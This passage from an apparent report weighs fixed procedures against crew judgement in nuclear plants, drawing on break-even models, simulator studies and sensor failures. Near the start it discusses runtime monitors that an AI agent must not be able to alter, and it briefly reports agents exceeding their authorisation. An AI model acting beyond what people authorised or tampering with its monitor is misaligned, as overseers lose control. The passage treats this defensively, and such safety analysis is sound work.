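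These figures assume that the monitor has correct information about which equipment has failed. A thermometer stuck at 100 °C would never trigger the fallback. The monitor needs at least one other independent measurement to detect such a fault, and determining which of the two is right is a separate problem. When that can't be determined, the cautious rule is to act on the reading that indicates more danger. If no trustworthy measurement remains, the monitor should treat the boundary as crossed and start the fixed response, just as a crew sets a failed channel to "tripped".

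The agent must also be unable to change the limit, the sensors the monitor relies on, or the switch that disconnects it. Written instructions to stay inside the boundary are not enough, because AI developers reported several cases in 2026 in which frontier agents went beyond what people had authorised.

Runtime assurance works best where the fallback leads to a state that stays safe without further action, such as a heater with its power off. It is less convincing for a nuclear reactor after an accident, where the fallback may depend on pumps, valves and operators' decisions.

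### What American reactors use AI for

Staff at operating American reactors use AI mainly to search and write documents. In August 2026, the company Atomic Canyon and industry groups made their Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available to the whole US fleet. NIVA helps plant staff find information in very large collections of documents, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that the industry first tried it for six months, and that early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors.

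The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum surveyed the field in October 2026. According to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a summary by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the survey found that nearly all 94 American reactors had been offered AI for their operations that year and that most had accepted. The tools described in the summary search records, help prepare submissions to the government, and find out how a plant solved a similar problem before. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, said he did not expect AI to make decisions about plant operations in the short or long term, because of regulation and risk.

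A document search can influence the response to a lost channel even when the crew makes the decision. If the crew asks for earlier failures of the same pump and the software misses the one that disabled both trains, the crew may underestimate the chance of a shared fault.

Vendors also want their AI used closer to the control room. Nuclearn (2026), another supplier of AI to the industry, announced in August that it would use data from plant simulators to develop decision support for operators. The announcement describes planned products and gives no test results.

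SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'* describes a July 2026 test at Purdue University in which an automated system adjusted a control device in a small research reactor over a remote connection. Researchers could refine the system using an AI model of the reactor. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* reports that Idaho National Laboratory plans to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI. Neither project shows that an agent can manage a power reactor with equipment out of service, but they suggest that the industry may eventually try it.

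Many in the industry still oppose giving AI control. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) reports one specialist's view that the industry will not let AI "take control" of reactors. In Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, the engineer Simay Akar warns about relying on models that people don't fully understand and about unexpected behaviour in extraordinary situations. Her second concern applies directly to partial redundancy, since unusual combinations of failed equipment are likely to be rare in any training data.

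An older Reuters Events article, *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, reported that the American, British and Canadian regulators were developing joint guidance on AI. It also described a research team that was sharing results with the NRC and had ruled out using its own AI systems for any safety-related function.

American rules already limit what an agent could do at a power reactor, whatever new guidance may add. Software could help a crew carry out the actions the licence requires. In an emergency, an agent could propose a departure from the licence and simulate its effects, but a licensed operator would have to approve the departure and would still need to decide whether to believe the simulation.

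## When a fixed rule beats judgement, in numbers

Palo Verde and the simulated accidents show that a written response can be wrong for the plant, and so can a crew's decision. Whether a rule or a crew should decide depends largely on how often each is wrong. The positions described so far rest on different guesses about those rates, and a small model can turn the guesses into measurable quantities.

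### The break-even point

Suppose that crews at many plants have to respond to faults. In most cases the plant is in the sort of state that the procedure writers had in mind, so the written response fits. The other cases are misfits. A response fails if it doesn't restore the safety function in time. The failure rates here are illustrative and come from no real plant:

| | Written response fits | Misfit |
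|---|---|---|
| Fixed response fails in | 1% of cases | 80% of cases |
| Free judgement fails in | 3% of cases | 30% of cases |

If 100 of 2,600 cases are misfits, crews that always follow the written response fail in 25 of the 2,500 fitting cases and 80 of the misfits, or 105 in all. Crews that always use their own judgement fail in 75 fitting cases and 30 misfits, which is also 105. The two policies therefore fail equally often, in 4.0% of cases, when about 3.8% of cases are misfits. The fixed response fails less often than judgement when misfits are rarer than this, and more often when they are more common.

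If *m* is the share of misfits, the policies do equal harm when 0.02 × (1 − *m*) = 0.50 × *m*. The left side is the extra harm from judgement in fitting cases, and the right side is the harm it avoids in misfits.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the default fails in 80% of misfits. That is plausible for an accident procedure that sends the crew down the wrong branch, but probably much too high for an action table that ends in a shutdown, because shutting down is safe in most of the situations the writers missed. If the default failed in only 35% of misfits, the break-even share would rise to about 29%. If it failed in fewer than 30%, the fixed rule would do better than judgement whatever the share of misfits.

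### Adding an escape clause

A third policy is for crews to follow the rule unless they recognise that it doesn't fit the situation, and then to use judgement. The emergency clause in American reactor regulations is a narrow version of this policy. Suppose that crews use the clause in 60% of the cases the rule doesn't fit, and wrongly use it in 5% of the cases the rule does fit.

In the same 2,600 cases, crews depart from the rule unnecessarily 125 times, which adds 2.5 failures to the original 25. They also depart in 60 of the 100 misfits, and 18 of those departures fail. In the other 40, they follow the rule and fail 32 times. The total is 77.5 failures, or 3.0% of cases, compared with 4.0% for either pure policy.

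About two-thirds of the departures in this example were unnecessary (125 out of 185). The clause still prevented more than a quarter of the failures, but an inspector who judged it only by the share of unnecessary departures would want to abolish it.

The benefit shrinks as crews get worse at telling misfits from fitting cases. The last column below assumes that crews use the clause in only 30% of misfits and wrongly use it in 20% of fitting cases.

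| Share of misfits | Fixed response | Free judgement | Escape clause, good recognition | Escape clause, poor recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% fail | 3.3% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 7.8% |

When misfits are 1% of cases, the clause is worse than no clause if misfits are poorly recognised. Fitting cases outnumber misfits by 99 to 1, so a small harm in many fitting cases outweighs a large benefit in a few misfits. With good recognition, the clause is the best of the three policies when misfits are between about 0.3% and 8.7% of cases.

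In the model, judgement is equally good whether crews use it all the time or only under the clause. In reality, it could be better under the clause, because the cases where a crew recognises that the rule doesn't fit are probably the easier ones. It could also be worse, because a crew that nearly always follows the rule gets little practice at using judgement.

### When misfits are the costlier accidents

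So far every failure has counted equally. A failure in a misfit may well do more damage, because misfits often involve more lost equipment, which leaves less to protect the core if the response fails. If a failure in a misfit is ten times as bad as one in a fitting case, the break-even share falls from 3.8% to 0.4%.

When 1% of cases are misfits, the fixed response still produces far fewer failures than judgement, 179 against 327 in 10,000 cases. But if each failure in a misfit case counts as ten, the fixed response totals 899, against 597 for judgement and 609 for the clause with good recognition. Two regulators with the same record could therefore choose opposite policies if one counted accidents and the other counted damage.

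But a failed improvisation may also do more harm than a failed rule, because an error of commission can disable equipment that a slow procedure would have left alone. If a failed judgement in a misfit does twice the harm of a failed rule, and all other failures count the same, the break-even share rises to about 9%.

### Heiner's reliability condition

An escape clause gives an imperfect decision-maker one more option, and the economist Ronald Heiner worked out in 1983 when an extra option helps. Living Economics' *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, a summary of his article of the same name, puts the condition in words. The expected gain from choosing the action when it is right must exceed the expected loss from choosing it when it is wrong. 荒木 (1990), in *意思決定の信頼性* ("Reliability of Decision Making"), derives the formula, which in simplified notation is:

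*r* ÷ *w* > (*l* ÷ *g*) × (1 − π) ÷ π

- *r* is the chance of choosing the action when it is the best one.
- *w* is the chance of choosing it when it is not.
- *g* is the net gain from choosing it rightly.
- *l* is the net loss from choosing it wrongly.
- π is the chance that the action is best.

The expected gain is π × *r* × *g* and the expected loss is (1 − π) × *w* × *l*. Rearranging the condition that the gain exceeds the loss gives the formula.

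In the example, the extra action is departing from the rule. When the case is a misfit, departing lowers the failure rate by 0.50, which is the gain *g*. The loss *l* is 0.02. If 1% of cases are misfits, the right side of the formula is 0.04 × 99, or about 4. A crew with good recognition has a ratio of 60 to 5, or 12, which is well above this threshold, while the crew with poor recognition falls below it with a ratio of 1.5.

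Heiner calls the right side the tolerance limit. It grows without bound as the situation that calls for the action becomes rarer. At one misfit in 1,000 it is about 40, and even the better crew falls short of it. He therefore expects people and organisations to leave out actions that would help only in rare conditions. On his account, a rigid procedure can be a sensible response to limited competence. A defender of discretion can reply that the limit also depends on *g*. If failures in misfits do ten times as much harm, the limit at one in 1,000 falls back to 4.

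Heiner also splits reliability into two stages, the quality of the information and the skill of the person using it. Suppose the instruments indicate a misfit in 90% of misfits and in 2% of cases where the rule fits. The crew departs from the rule two-thirds of the time when the instruments indicate a misfit, and 4% of the time when they don't. Overall, the crew departs from the rule in about 60% of misfits and 5% of cases where it fits, which are the figures for good recognition. The ratio between the two rates is 45 for the instruments alone, but only about 12 for instruments and crew together. 荒木 points out that better information does little for someone who cannot use it reliably.

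Suppose the plant loses some instrument channels, and the remaining ones indicate a misfit in only 60% of misfits and in 10% of fitting cases. The same crew's combined ratio falls to about 4, so at 1% misfits the clause becomes almost worthless. Losing instruments can make misfits more common, which strengthens the case for discretion, but it also makes them harder to recognise. Losing a pump can also make misfits more common, but it doesn't make them harder to recognise if the crew knows about the loss.

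### Mechanical prediction and the broken leg

In 1954, Paul Meehl published a review of about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of a simple statistical formula. The outcomes included success at college and whether offenders would reoffend. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, and were more accurate in almost every study. In a 1996 preface, quoted by Pollock in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that the evidence had continued to show the same result.

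*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared mechanical methods with clinicians' judgement. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In one experiment, 29 clinicians judged from test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The experimenter fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, then tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They weighed the test scores the same way every time, though they contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked. Inconsistency of this kind would presumably account for some of the 3% failure rate for judgement in cases that the rule fits.

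Clinicians objected that every patient is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. Defenders of operator discretion make a similar argument about damaged plants. The objection has some force for a crew that knows a relevant fact about its own plant, but much less for a regulator, who must choose one policy for many plants and accept the overall failure rate that results.

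Meehl allowed an exception for such facts. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg, we should disregard the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data. In Heiner's terms, a broken leg justifies a departure from the formula because *w* is tiny, meaning that people seldom think they see a broken leg when there isn't one.

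Palo Verde had a broken leg of this kind. The blowdown monitors were silent because their lines had closed, which a crew could have confirmed from the valve positions. A supervisor's feeling that the readings look like a rupture is likely to be wrong more often than such a check. An escape clause could therefore require the crew to name a checkable fact showing that an assumption behind the written step is false. This would keep *w* low, but the crew could not use the clause when they sense that the step doesn't fit and cannot yet explain why.

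Meehl's comparison doesn't apply directly to reactors. His formulas came from records of many similar cases, while emergency procedures are based mainly on engineering analysis. Kahneman and Klein list what a good algorithm needs, including an adequate set of variables, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A plant with an odd combination of failures may have none of these. The written rule then loses the advantage formulas had in the studies, though this alone doesn't make the crew's judgement better.

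### Can operators become skilled at rare failures?

Kahneman, known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein, known for studying experts who judge well, agreed on two conditions for trusting professional intuition, though they had expected to disagree. The environment must provide valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. People must also have enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

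Fire commanders often meet both conditions. Klein found that they usually think of a single plan, run through it mentally, and adopt it if they see no flaw. This works because the first plan comes from a large memory of earlier fires. But Kahneman and Klein note that firefighters have had no chance to learn the rules for some fires, such as one in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding.

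A rare plant failure resembles that skyscraper. It probably meets the first condition in principle, because water and heat obey the same physics in a damaged plant as in a healthy one, but broken instruments weaken the cues. The second condition is harder to meet. If a crew practised 50 simulated faults a year and 1% were misfits, it would see a misfit about once every two years, and probably a different one each time.

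Plants could include more misfits in training, and a simulator gives fast feedback, but operators can learn from it only what its programmers put into it. The sessions on tube ruptures at Palo Verde made operators better at recognising a pattern of alarms that differed from the real plant's. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lesson from feedback.

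Kahneman and Klein conclude that people cannot reliably tell a skilled intuition from a faulty one by how sure they feel, so a crew's confidence is little help in deciding when to trust its judgement. Expertise is also uneven, and an operator who is excellent at routine shutdowns may be poor at handling a failure that looks only slightly different.

However, they count noticing an abnormal situation as one mark of real expertise. Operators may therefore be better at recognising that a written step doesn't fit the situation than at inventing a response. If so, a plant would gain most from a clause under which the crew switches to another tested response, such as a procedure that needs no diagnosis, when a written step doesn't fit. The crew would improvise only after running out of tested responses.

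### Which quantities are in dispute

Defenders of fixed responses expect misfits to be rare and crews to see them where there are none. Supporters of full coverage would rewrite the procedures to reduce the share of misfits. Supporters of sufficient coverage would say that 80% is far too high, because they expect strict use of the procedures to protect the core even in a misfit.

Defenders of operator discretion expect misfits to be more common and operators to recognise them better. Massaiu cites reviews that found untypical conditions in most significant events, but these are weaker evidence that misfits are common than they seem, because a review of bad outcomes would find mostly misfits even if misfits were rare. In the break-even example, misfits are under 4% of cases but 76% of the failures under a fixed rule.

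Advocates of risk-informed completion times think the part of a fixed rule that fits poorly is its deadline. The comparison should therefore measure how often errors in the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) produce a worse deadline than the fixed one, and how much worse it is.

Supporters of AI agents mainly claim a lower failure rate in misfits. The trials by Vyas and colleagues provide almost no evidence about recognition, because the agents knew from the start where the fault was. People who would confine AI to advice need it to raise *r* without raising *w*, but a tool that suggests departures too freely could raise both.

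Simulator studies can measure how well crews recognise misfits and how often they fail in each kind of case, but not what share of cases are misfits, because the experimenters choose the scenarios. Estimating that share requires operating records that include the uneventful cases, in which a channel failed, the crew followed the written procedure and nothing else went wrong.

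## Simulator evidence on crews that depart from procedures

A full-scope simulator reproduces a plant's whole control room, so researchers can give many crews the same fault and count how many work out what is wrong. They can choose a fault that the written procedures don't cover, which makes the run a misfit as the break-even model uses the term. Roth and colleagues did this at two American plants in 1994, and Norway's Halden laboratory later did it with Swedish and American crews.

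### Two accidents at two plants

Roth and colleagues used two basic accidents, with a different version at each plant. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part, some from the regular shifts and others consisting of administrative staff who held operating licences. The researchers filmed the crews and distinguished actions that the current procedure step called for from those the crews took on their own initiative. They kept 38 runs and discarded four, two because most of the crew already knew the scenario and two because the crew set off a safety system by accident.

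In the first accident, coolant leaked from the reactor into the residual heat removal system, a low-pressure system that cools the core after shutdown. A relief valve in that system discharged into a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst, so the early alarms resembled those of a simple leak inside containment. Following the procedures, the crews turned to the instructions for that kind of leak. At the first plant, a pipe in the low-pressure system then broke in another building. At the second, a heat exchanger broke and let reactor coolant into a separate cooling-water system.

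An alarm at the first plant signalled high pressure in the low-pressure system, but six of the 11 crews did not notice it among the other alarms. Four of the five crews that noticed it located the problem early. Four of the six that missed it had to wait for a trainer, playing an operator elsewhere in the plant, to phone and tell them about the leak or give them a strong hint. Of the other two, one considered everything that could have fed the burst tank and then found the alarm on a printout, and the other never located the leak.

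The researchers suppressed that alarm at the second plant. Although no step instructed the crews to look for missing signs, five of the nine still realised early on that this was not a simple leak, because the reactor was losing pressure quickly and the containment showed too few signs of escaping coolant.

In the second accident, the steam generators lost all their feedwater. The procedure for restoring it required the crew to open and then close a relief valve on the pressuriser. The valve then leaked, although its indicator showed it closed. The procedures gave no guidance on this leak. Its early signs were falling pressure and water level, which the crew's efforts to cool the plant would also cause.

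| Accident | Crews facing the hidden fault | What they had to work out | Crews that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak into low-pressure system, first plant | 11 | One leak explained all the alarms | 8 |
| Leak into low-pressure system, second plant | 9 | The contaminated cooling water came from that system | 7 |
| Feedwater never restored, first plant | 8 | The pressuriser was leaking | 5 |
| Feedwater restored, second plant | 7 | The pressuriser was leaking | 5 |

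Three more crews in the last version had shut a second valve in the same line at the start, so the leak never affected them.

By this count, crews missed the hidden fault in 10 of 35 runs, or 29%. In their summary, Roth and colleagues put the share of crews in difficulty at about 10%, but they counted only one crew per scenario. The 29% figure is the better guide to how often a trained crew misdiagnoses a fault of this kind. It would be far too high for ordinary faults, because researchers chose these faults because they were hard to diagnose.

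### Giving up a train to save coolant

At the first plant, crews could try to stop the leak by closing a valve that cut off one train of the low-pressure system. That train was also part of the emergency cooling, so closing the valve meant giving up some redundancy. Crews had to decide whether to do this without a specific instruction in their procedure. Ten of the 11 crews considered closing the valve, and six closed it promptly. Of the four that waited, three wanted a written instruction and one wanted to confirm first that the other train worked.

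In one crew, an operator objected that they would be disabling emergency cooling during a loss of coolant. A colleague replied that the reactor's pressure was still too high for the pump to deliver any water, so they would lose nothing for the moment. Another crew noted that it could reopen the valve if necessary. Crews tended to check whether the plant needed the function now, whether they could undo the action, and whether something else could do the same job. A plant could write those checks into an escape clause, so that crews without an instruction would at least have a standard way to decide.

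At the second plant, one crew had heard that the train with the broken heat exchanger was out of service. The supervisor apparently took this to mean that closed valves already separated it from the rest of the plant. Nobody corrected him, and the crew never tried to isolate the heat exchanger. A rule requiring the crew to confirm the valve positions of any train listed as unavailable could have prevented this.

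Some crews paused the procedure until they had dealt with the leak. Others split up, so that some members investigated while the supervisor continued the procedure. On average, the six crews that split up reached the cooldown procedure 33 minutes after the reactor trip, compared with 52 minutes for the ten that did not. Crews may therefore be able to use their own judgement without pausing the procedure, provided that the two groups tell each other what they are doing. In one run, the investigators had shut off a cooling loop that the procedure required a few steps later, and the crew avoided an impasse only because the investigators told the supervisor.

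### A skipped step that was right five times in seven

Two crews at the second plant wrongly left safety injection off after mistaking a leak for the effect of their own cooling. Safety injection pumps emergency water into the reactor. The two were among seven crews that reached a step that called for it if the pressure was too low. All seven had low pressure and skipped the step. The five without a leak were right to do so, because starting injection needlessly could have made them lose the feedwater they had just recovered.

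The crews departed from the rule in all seven runs, and departing was correct in five of them. Because they departed whether or not the rule was right, Heiner's *r* and *w* were equal, and the crews did no better than a standing instruction to skip the step would have done. Seven runs are too few to show that crews in general can't tell these cases apart, but they do show that a high share of correct departures is poor evidence that crews can.

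The written criteria had mixed results. A separate page told crews to start injection if they could not keep the water level in the pressuriser above 4%. Five crews met this criterion, and none had a leak. One obeyed immediately and started an injection it didn't need. The page also told crews to start injection if they lost subcooling, the margin between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point. By the researchers' count, only the two crews with a leak met that criterion. One then started injection, and the other had not recognised that it met the criterion when the run ended.

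In this small sample, the subcooling criterion alone would have done better than either the full page or the crews' judgement, which supports the full-coverage view. One of the gaps in the leak scenario was that the first plant's text had no direct route to the right leak procedure. The industry's latest guidelines had already closed this gap when Roth and colleagues reported their results.

### Manual action in place of an automatic one

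When an automatic function is unavailable, the crew may have to replace it. The procedure for lost feedwater deliberately created this situation by telling crews to block the automatic signal for safety injection, so that a later step would not trigger injection by mistake. After that, crews could only start injection by hand. At the first plant, six of the eight crews discussed doing so as conditions worsened. Four of them decided against it because they could find no instruction to inject. Only one crew was in favour, and it waited on the advice of its technical advisor. Injection could have delayed the return of feedwater, so not starting it wasn't clearly a mistake.

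The leaking relief valve is a cleaner test, because a crew could try to stop the leak at little risk by closing the second valve in the line. *P-203*, an NRC training course (Boring and Gertman, 2016), defines a human error probability as the likelihood that staff will fail to take the correct action or will take a wrong one. Analysts can divide this into failure during cognition (not working out what to do) and failure during execution.

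Three of the eight crews did not identify the leak. A fourth did, but its supervisor left the second valve open because he feared he might not be able to reopen it later. The action therefore failed in four of eight runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 16% to 84%.

Engineers assumed a 1% failure rate for using the manual trip button, which is a much simpler task than finding a leak that researchers have disguised, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But the simulator runs could not have confirmed the 1%, because that would take about 300 runs without a failure.

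This matters for risk-informed completion times that rely on a manual action as the backup. A very low error probability is plausible if a clear alarm prompts a practised action. But if the crew must first distinguish a fault from the effects of its own actions, the plant should have simulator results for that task before it relies on an error probability like 1%.

Crews also make mistakes when they are trying to follow the text. In 20 runs of the lost-feedwater accident, three crews missed an instruction to change to another procedure and read on. All three noticed within two steps, when they reached an instruction to check an automatic action that they knew had not occurred and was not needed. They caught the mistake because they understood the plant, and would have continued further in the wrong procedure if they had followed the text literally. Software that executes written steps would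 presumably not have missed the instruction, but it couldn't have detected that the next step made no sense.

### The Halden crews

The first of the three Halden studies that Massaiu reviews was the International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study, which tested analysts' predictions and used 14 crews from a Swedish plant. In one scenario, modelled on Palo Verde, the crews had no radiation readings to reveal the burst tube. Nine of the 14 moved to the tube-rupture procedure without meeting the written condition for entering it.

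Most crews that used their own judgement in the complex scenarios completed the required tasks, while those that followed the procedures literally failed, usually by missing a time limit. But the nine crews switched from one tested procedure to another, so their success is better evidence for letting crews choose among written responses than for letting them improvise.

Some people in the industry attributed these departures to a permissive culture at the Swedish plant. The second study tested five crews from three American plants, who had a stricter reputation. In one scenario, the crews could not isolate a coolant leak by following the procedures. Massaiu lists 13 actions that crews took on their own initiative, such as sending someone to inspect the area, studying plant diagrams and closing extra valves. Three crews took 11 or 12 of these actions, one took three, and one took only one.

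He says those two crews did not try to find or isolate the leak beyond the procedures, although he lists one of them as trying some valves again. He does not report whether anyone's efforts stopped the leak. Three of the five crews came from the same plant and did 12, 11 and three of the listed things, so the plant's policy can't fully explain the difference.

The same five crews also faced a total loss of heat removal through the steam generators. They had to cool the core for a time with high-pressure injection, a less desirable method:

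| Crew | Extra activities in the leak scenario, out of 13 | Minutes on high-pressure injection | Problems from backup water tanks emptying into the reactor | Cooled too fast, straining the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 57 | No | No |
| 2 | 11 | 96 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3 | 137 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 118 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 11 | 73 | No | No |

Crews 3 and 4, which followed the written procedures most closely, had the two longest times and the most problems. Even if strictness made no difference, those two crews would have had the two longest times by chance one time in ten.

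The third study came closest to counting every departure. It used four scenarios and six crews from the same Swedish plant as the first study. The researchers recorded every intentional action that the current procedure step did not call for, including actions taken early. They judged that about 60% of these departures had positive consequences for the plant.

Massaiu does not report how many departures there were, or how many of the rest were harmful rather than neutral. If all the rest were harmful, departures would still have been beneficial overall as long as the average harmful one did less than one and a half times as much harm as the average helpful one did good. Small departures, such as checking an extra reading, probably meet that condition, but disabling a working pump may not. The 60% figure is therefore not enough to settle the argument until somebody also measures how large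 the effects were.

### Scenarios built to defeat the text

The American scenarios at Halden were designed so that following the procedures literally would cause problems at critical points. In one scenario, two steam generators leaked, and a crew that kept to the text would find and isolate only one of them. Strict crews predictably did badly on such tasks. The result shows that flexible crews could cope when the procedure was inadequate, but not that they would do better than strict crews when it was adequate. A fair comparison would include many ordinary accidents in which departing from the procedure could only waste time or do damage.

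The scenario designers had not planned some of the strict crews' difficulties. For example, the procedures told crews to have radiation measured on the steam generators' sampling lines, which required someone in the control room to open the valves first. When staff at the lines called to ask for this, one crew decided to wait until the procedure explicitly told it to open the valves, then forgot, and so lost a chance to correct its diagnosis. Massaiu also reports that stricter crews had more avoidable releases, more delays and smaller safety margins. These results are better evidence against strict adherence than the planned failures, though they come from the same unusual accidents.

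In the first Halden study, the researchers counted a crew as failing if it missed a time limit, but a defender of sufficient coverage would ask whether the core was in danger. Massaiu reports the missed limits without saying whether the procedure would eventually have protected the core. The delay counts against strict adherence only if it led to damage or a release, or left the plant vulnerable to a later fault.

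The strict crews may also have been weaker. Massaiu notes that less proficient crews often follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them. Poor understanding could then have caused both the strictness and the bad results, in which case telling those crews to use their own judgement would not have helped. The table of five American crews doesn't show whether strictness or poor understanding caused the bad results.

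The third study allows a partial check, because its researchers also rated each crew's overall performance. The ratings did not correlate with the number of departures. This counts against the idea that following procedures strictly is just a sign of a weak crew. It is also a problem for defenders of discretion, because if departures usually help, crews that departed more often should have performed better.

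The share of a crew's departures that succeeded had a medium correlation with its performance. Weaker crews' departures failed more often, but this evidently did not make them depart less. If a plant gave every crew the same discretion, the crews least able to judge a departure would therefore make the worst ones. The plant could reasonably require a crew to show good judgement in the simulator before giving it more freedom.

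Even these correlations are uncertain. If each of the six crews counts as one observation, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and a medium one would fall well short. A successful departure may also have raised the crew's rating, which would itself produce some correlation. Roth and colleagues had a similar problem. They found that the weakest crew in each scenario scored lower on communication, coordination and adaptability, but the researcher who gave all the scores had already prepared the transcripts, so she knew how each crew had done.

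It isn't always clear what counts as adherence, either. One step in the 1994 leak scenarios required crews to check whether the pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing". It was falling when 12 crews reached this step, but nine of them answered as if it were stable. They had learned in training to do this when their own cooling explained the fall, because the step was meant to detect a broken steam or feedwater line. All nine answers departed from the literal wording, but the procedure's writers would have considered them correct.

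A stronger experiment would randomly assign crews either to follow the procedures literally or to depart from them when they saw good reason. Both groups would face the same mix of ordinary accidents, which the procedures fit, and accidents that they don't fit. Random assignment would balance skill between the groups, and the ordinary accidents would show how often discretion does harm when the procedures fit. The break-even model requires that figure, which none of these studies measured.

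### How often real plants produce misfits

The researchers chose every scenario, so the results can't show how common misfits are in real plants. However, Massaiu reports that crews in Halden's American scenarios, which ran longer than training sessions usually do, found the procedures harder to apply as time went on. This happened even without new malfunctions, because the written guidance became less detailed and depended more on the situation. The share of misfits may therefore depend on how long an accident lasts as well as how unusual its cause is. A crew could reasonably have little discretion in the first half hour and more after several hours.

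Boring and Gertman cite an estimate that human error was a root cause of 65 to 85% of incidents in the commercial nuclear industry. This doesn't show that decisions should be taken away from operators, because a list of incidents leaves out the occasions when operators prevented one. It also doesn't distinguish a crew that wrongly departed from a procedure from one that followed a bad procedure, and some of the errors the course discusses occurred in design or maintenance.

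As at Palo Verde, simulator training misled the crew at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina. In March 2010, an electrical fault started a fire there. During the recovery, operators reset a protective relay too soon, which restored power to the damaged equipment and caused a second fire. Boring and Gertman list the earlier simulator training among the causes because it had given the crew a false picture of how the plant would respond. If a simulator has an error of this kind, researchers who use it to measure judgement would give a crew credit for an expectation that is wrong in the real plant.

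## Telling which channel to trust: evidence from real failures

In the simulator studies, the researchers knew which readings were false because they had arranged the faults. Real crews have to work out which readings are false, and so would any system that decided in their place. A written rule for a failed channel helps only after somebody has correctly identified which channel failed. A risk calculation needs a correct list of the equipment out of service, and the AI agents in the trials by Vyas and colleagues started with the fault already located.

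Four well-known failures show how hard it can be to tell which channel to trust. At the Forsmark nuclear plant, the failed channels went dead. In the other three, which involved airflow-measuring vanes on three types of aircraft, the failed channels kept sending readings.

### Forsmark 1: channels that went dead

On 25 July 2006, a short circuit in the switchyard outside Forsmark 1, a Swedish reactor, cut the plant off from the grid and sent a voltage surge into the plant. The reactor has four emergency power trains, and two are enough to keep the core cool. Each has a diesel generator and a battery-backed supply for instruments and controls. The surge made the battery-backed supplies in two trains shut off. The diesels in those trains started but could not connect, because the circuits that measured their speed ran on those supplies.

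The reactor shut down automatically and the other two trains kept the core covered with water. Many control-room displays went out when the two failed trains lost power, so the operators had less information than usual. After about 20 minutes, they restored power to both trains by hand.

The crew's task was easier than it might have been. A power train without voltage has clearly failed, and a blank display at least doesn't give a false reading. The two working trains also gave the crew time. But those trains contained the same kind of equipment as the failed ones, so a somewhat different surge might have disabled all four, leaving no working train to rely on, whether the response was fixed by a rule or left to a good crew. The plant's main remedy was to change the equipment so that a surge would be less likely to disable the battery-backed supplies and the diesels together.

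### Perpignan: two sensors that agreed

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. The Airbus A320 family has three sensors that measure the angle, each with a small vane that turns in the airflow. The flight computers use the readings to stop a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall.

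In November 2008, a crew took off from Perpignan, France, to check the systems of an A320 that XL Airways Germany was about to return to its owner. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, a summary of the French investigation, traces the accident to a wash three days earlier, when workers rinsed the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of them and froze when the aircraft reached 32,000 feet. The vanes on both sensors stuck at almost the same angle, which was normal for cruising.

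Later, at only 3,000 feet, the crew decided to test the stall protection. They slowed down and waited for it to act, but it never did, because the frozen sensors still indicated a cruising angle. Meanwhile, the automatic trim moved the horizontal stabiliser, a tail surface that helps set the nose's position, to full nose-up. The third sensor was working, and a stall warning sounded at about the right angle. The crew first responded as prescribed, but by then the flight controls had dropped into a simpler mode without automatic trim, and the stabiliser stayed at full nose-up. With the engines at high thrust, the nose pitched up, the crew lost control, and all seven people on board died.

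The aircraft's computers estimate its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned. When the two estimates disagreed, the aircraft displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it. No one reacted to a later message to trim by hand either.

The crew's programme of checks also listed speeds for the test, but they did not take these into account. Stopping at the listed speed would probably have saved them even if they had never learned that the sensors had frozen, which is strong support for a fixed limit.

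The flight is also evidence against improvising, though not all of the improvising was the crew's choice. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an air traffic controller had refused their request for test manoeuvres, and they had to adapt as they went. Their programme was based on one that Airbus uses with specially trained test crews. The investigators recommended that European regulators require airlines to define such flights precisely in their manuals, including the training crews need.

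### Lufthansa 1829: the same fault with the opposite effect

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board climbed out of Bilbao in rain. Within ten minutes, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had stuck at about 4.5°. Airbus attributed this to freezing. The German accident investigator, BFU (2015), was present when the manufacturer examined the sensors and found no dirt, damage or defect that would explain why they stuck.

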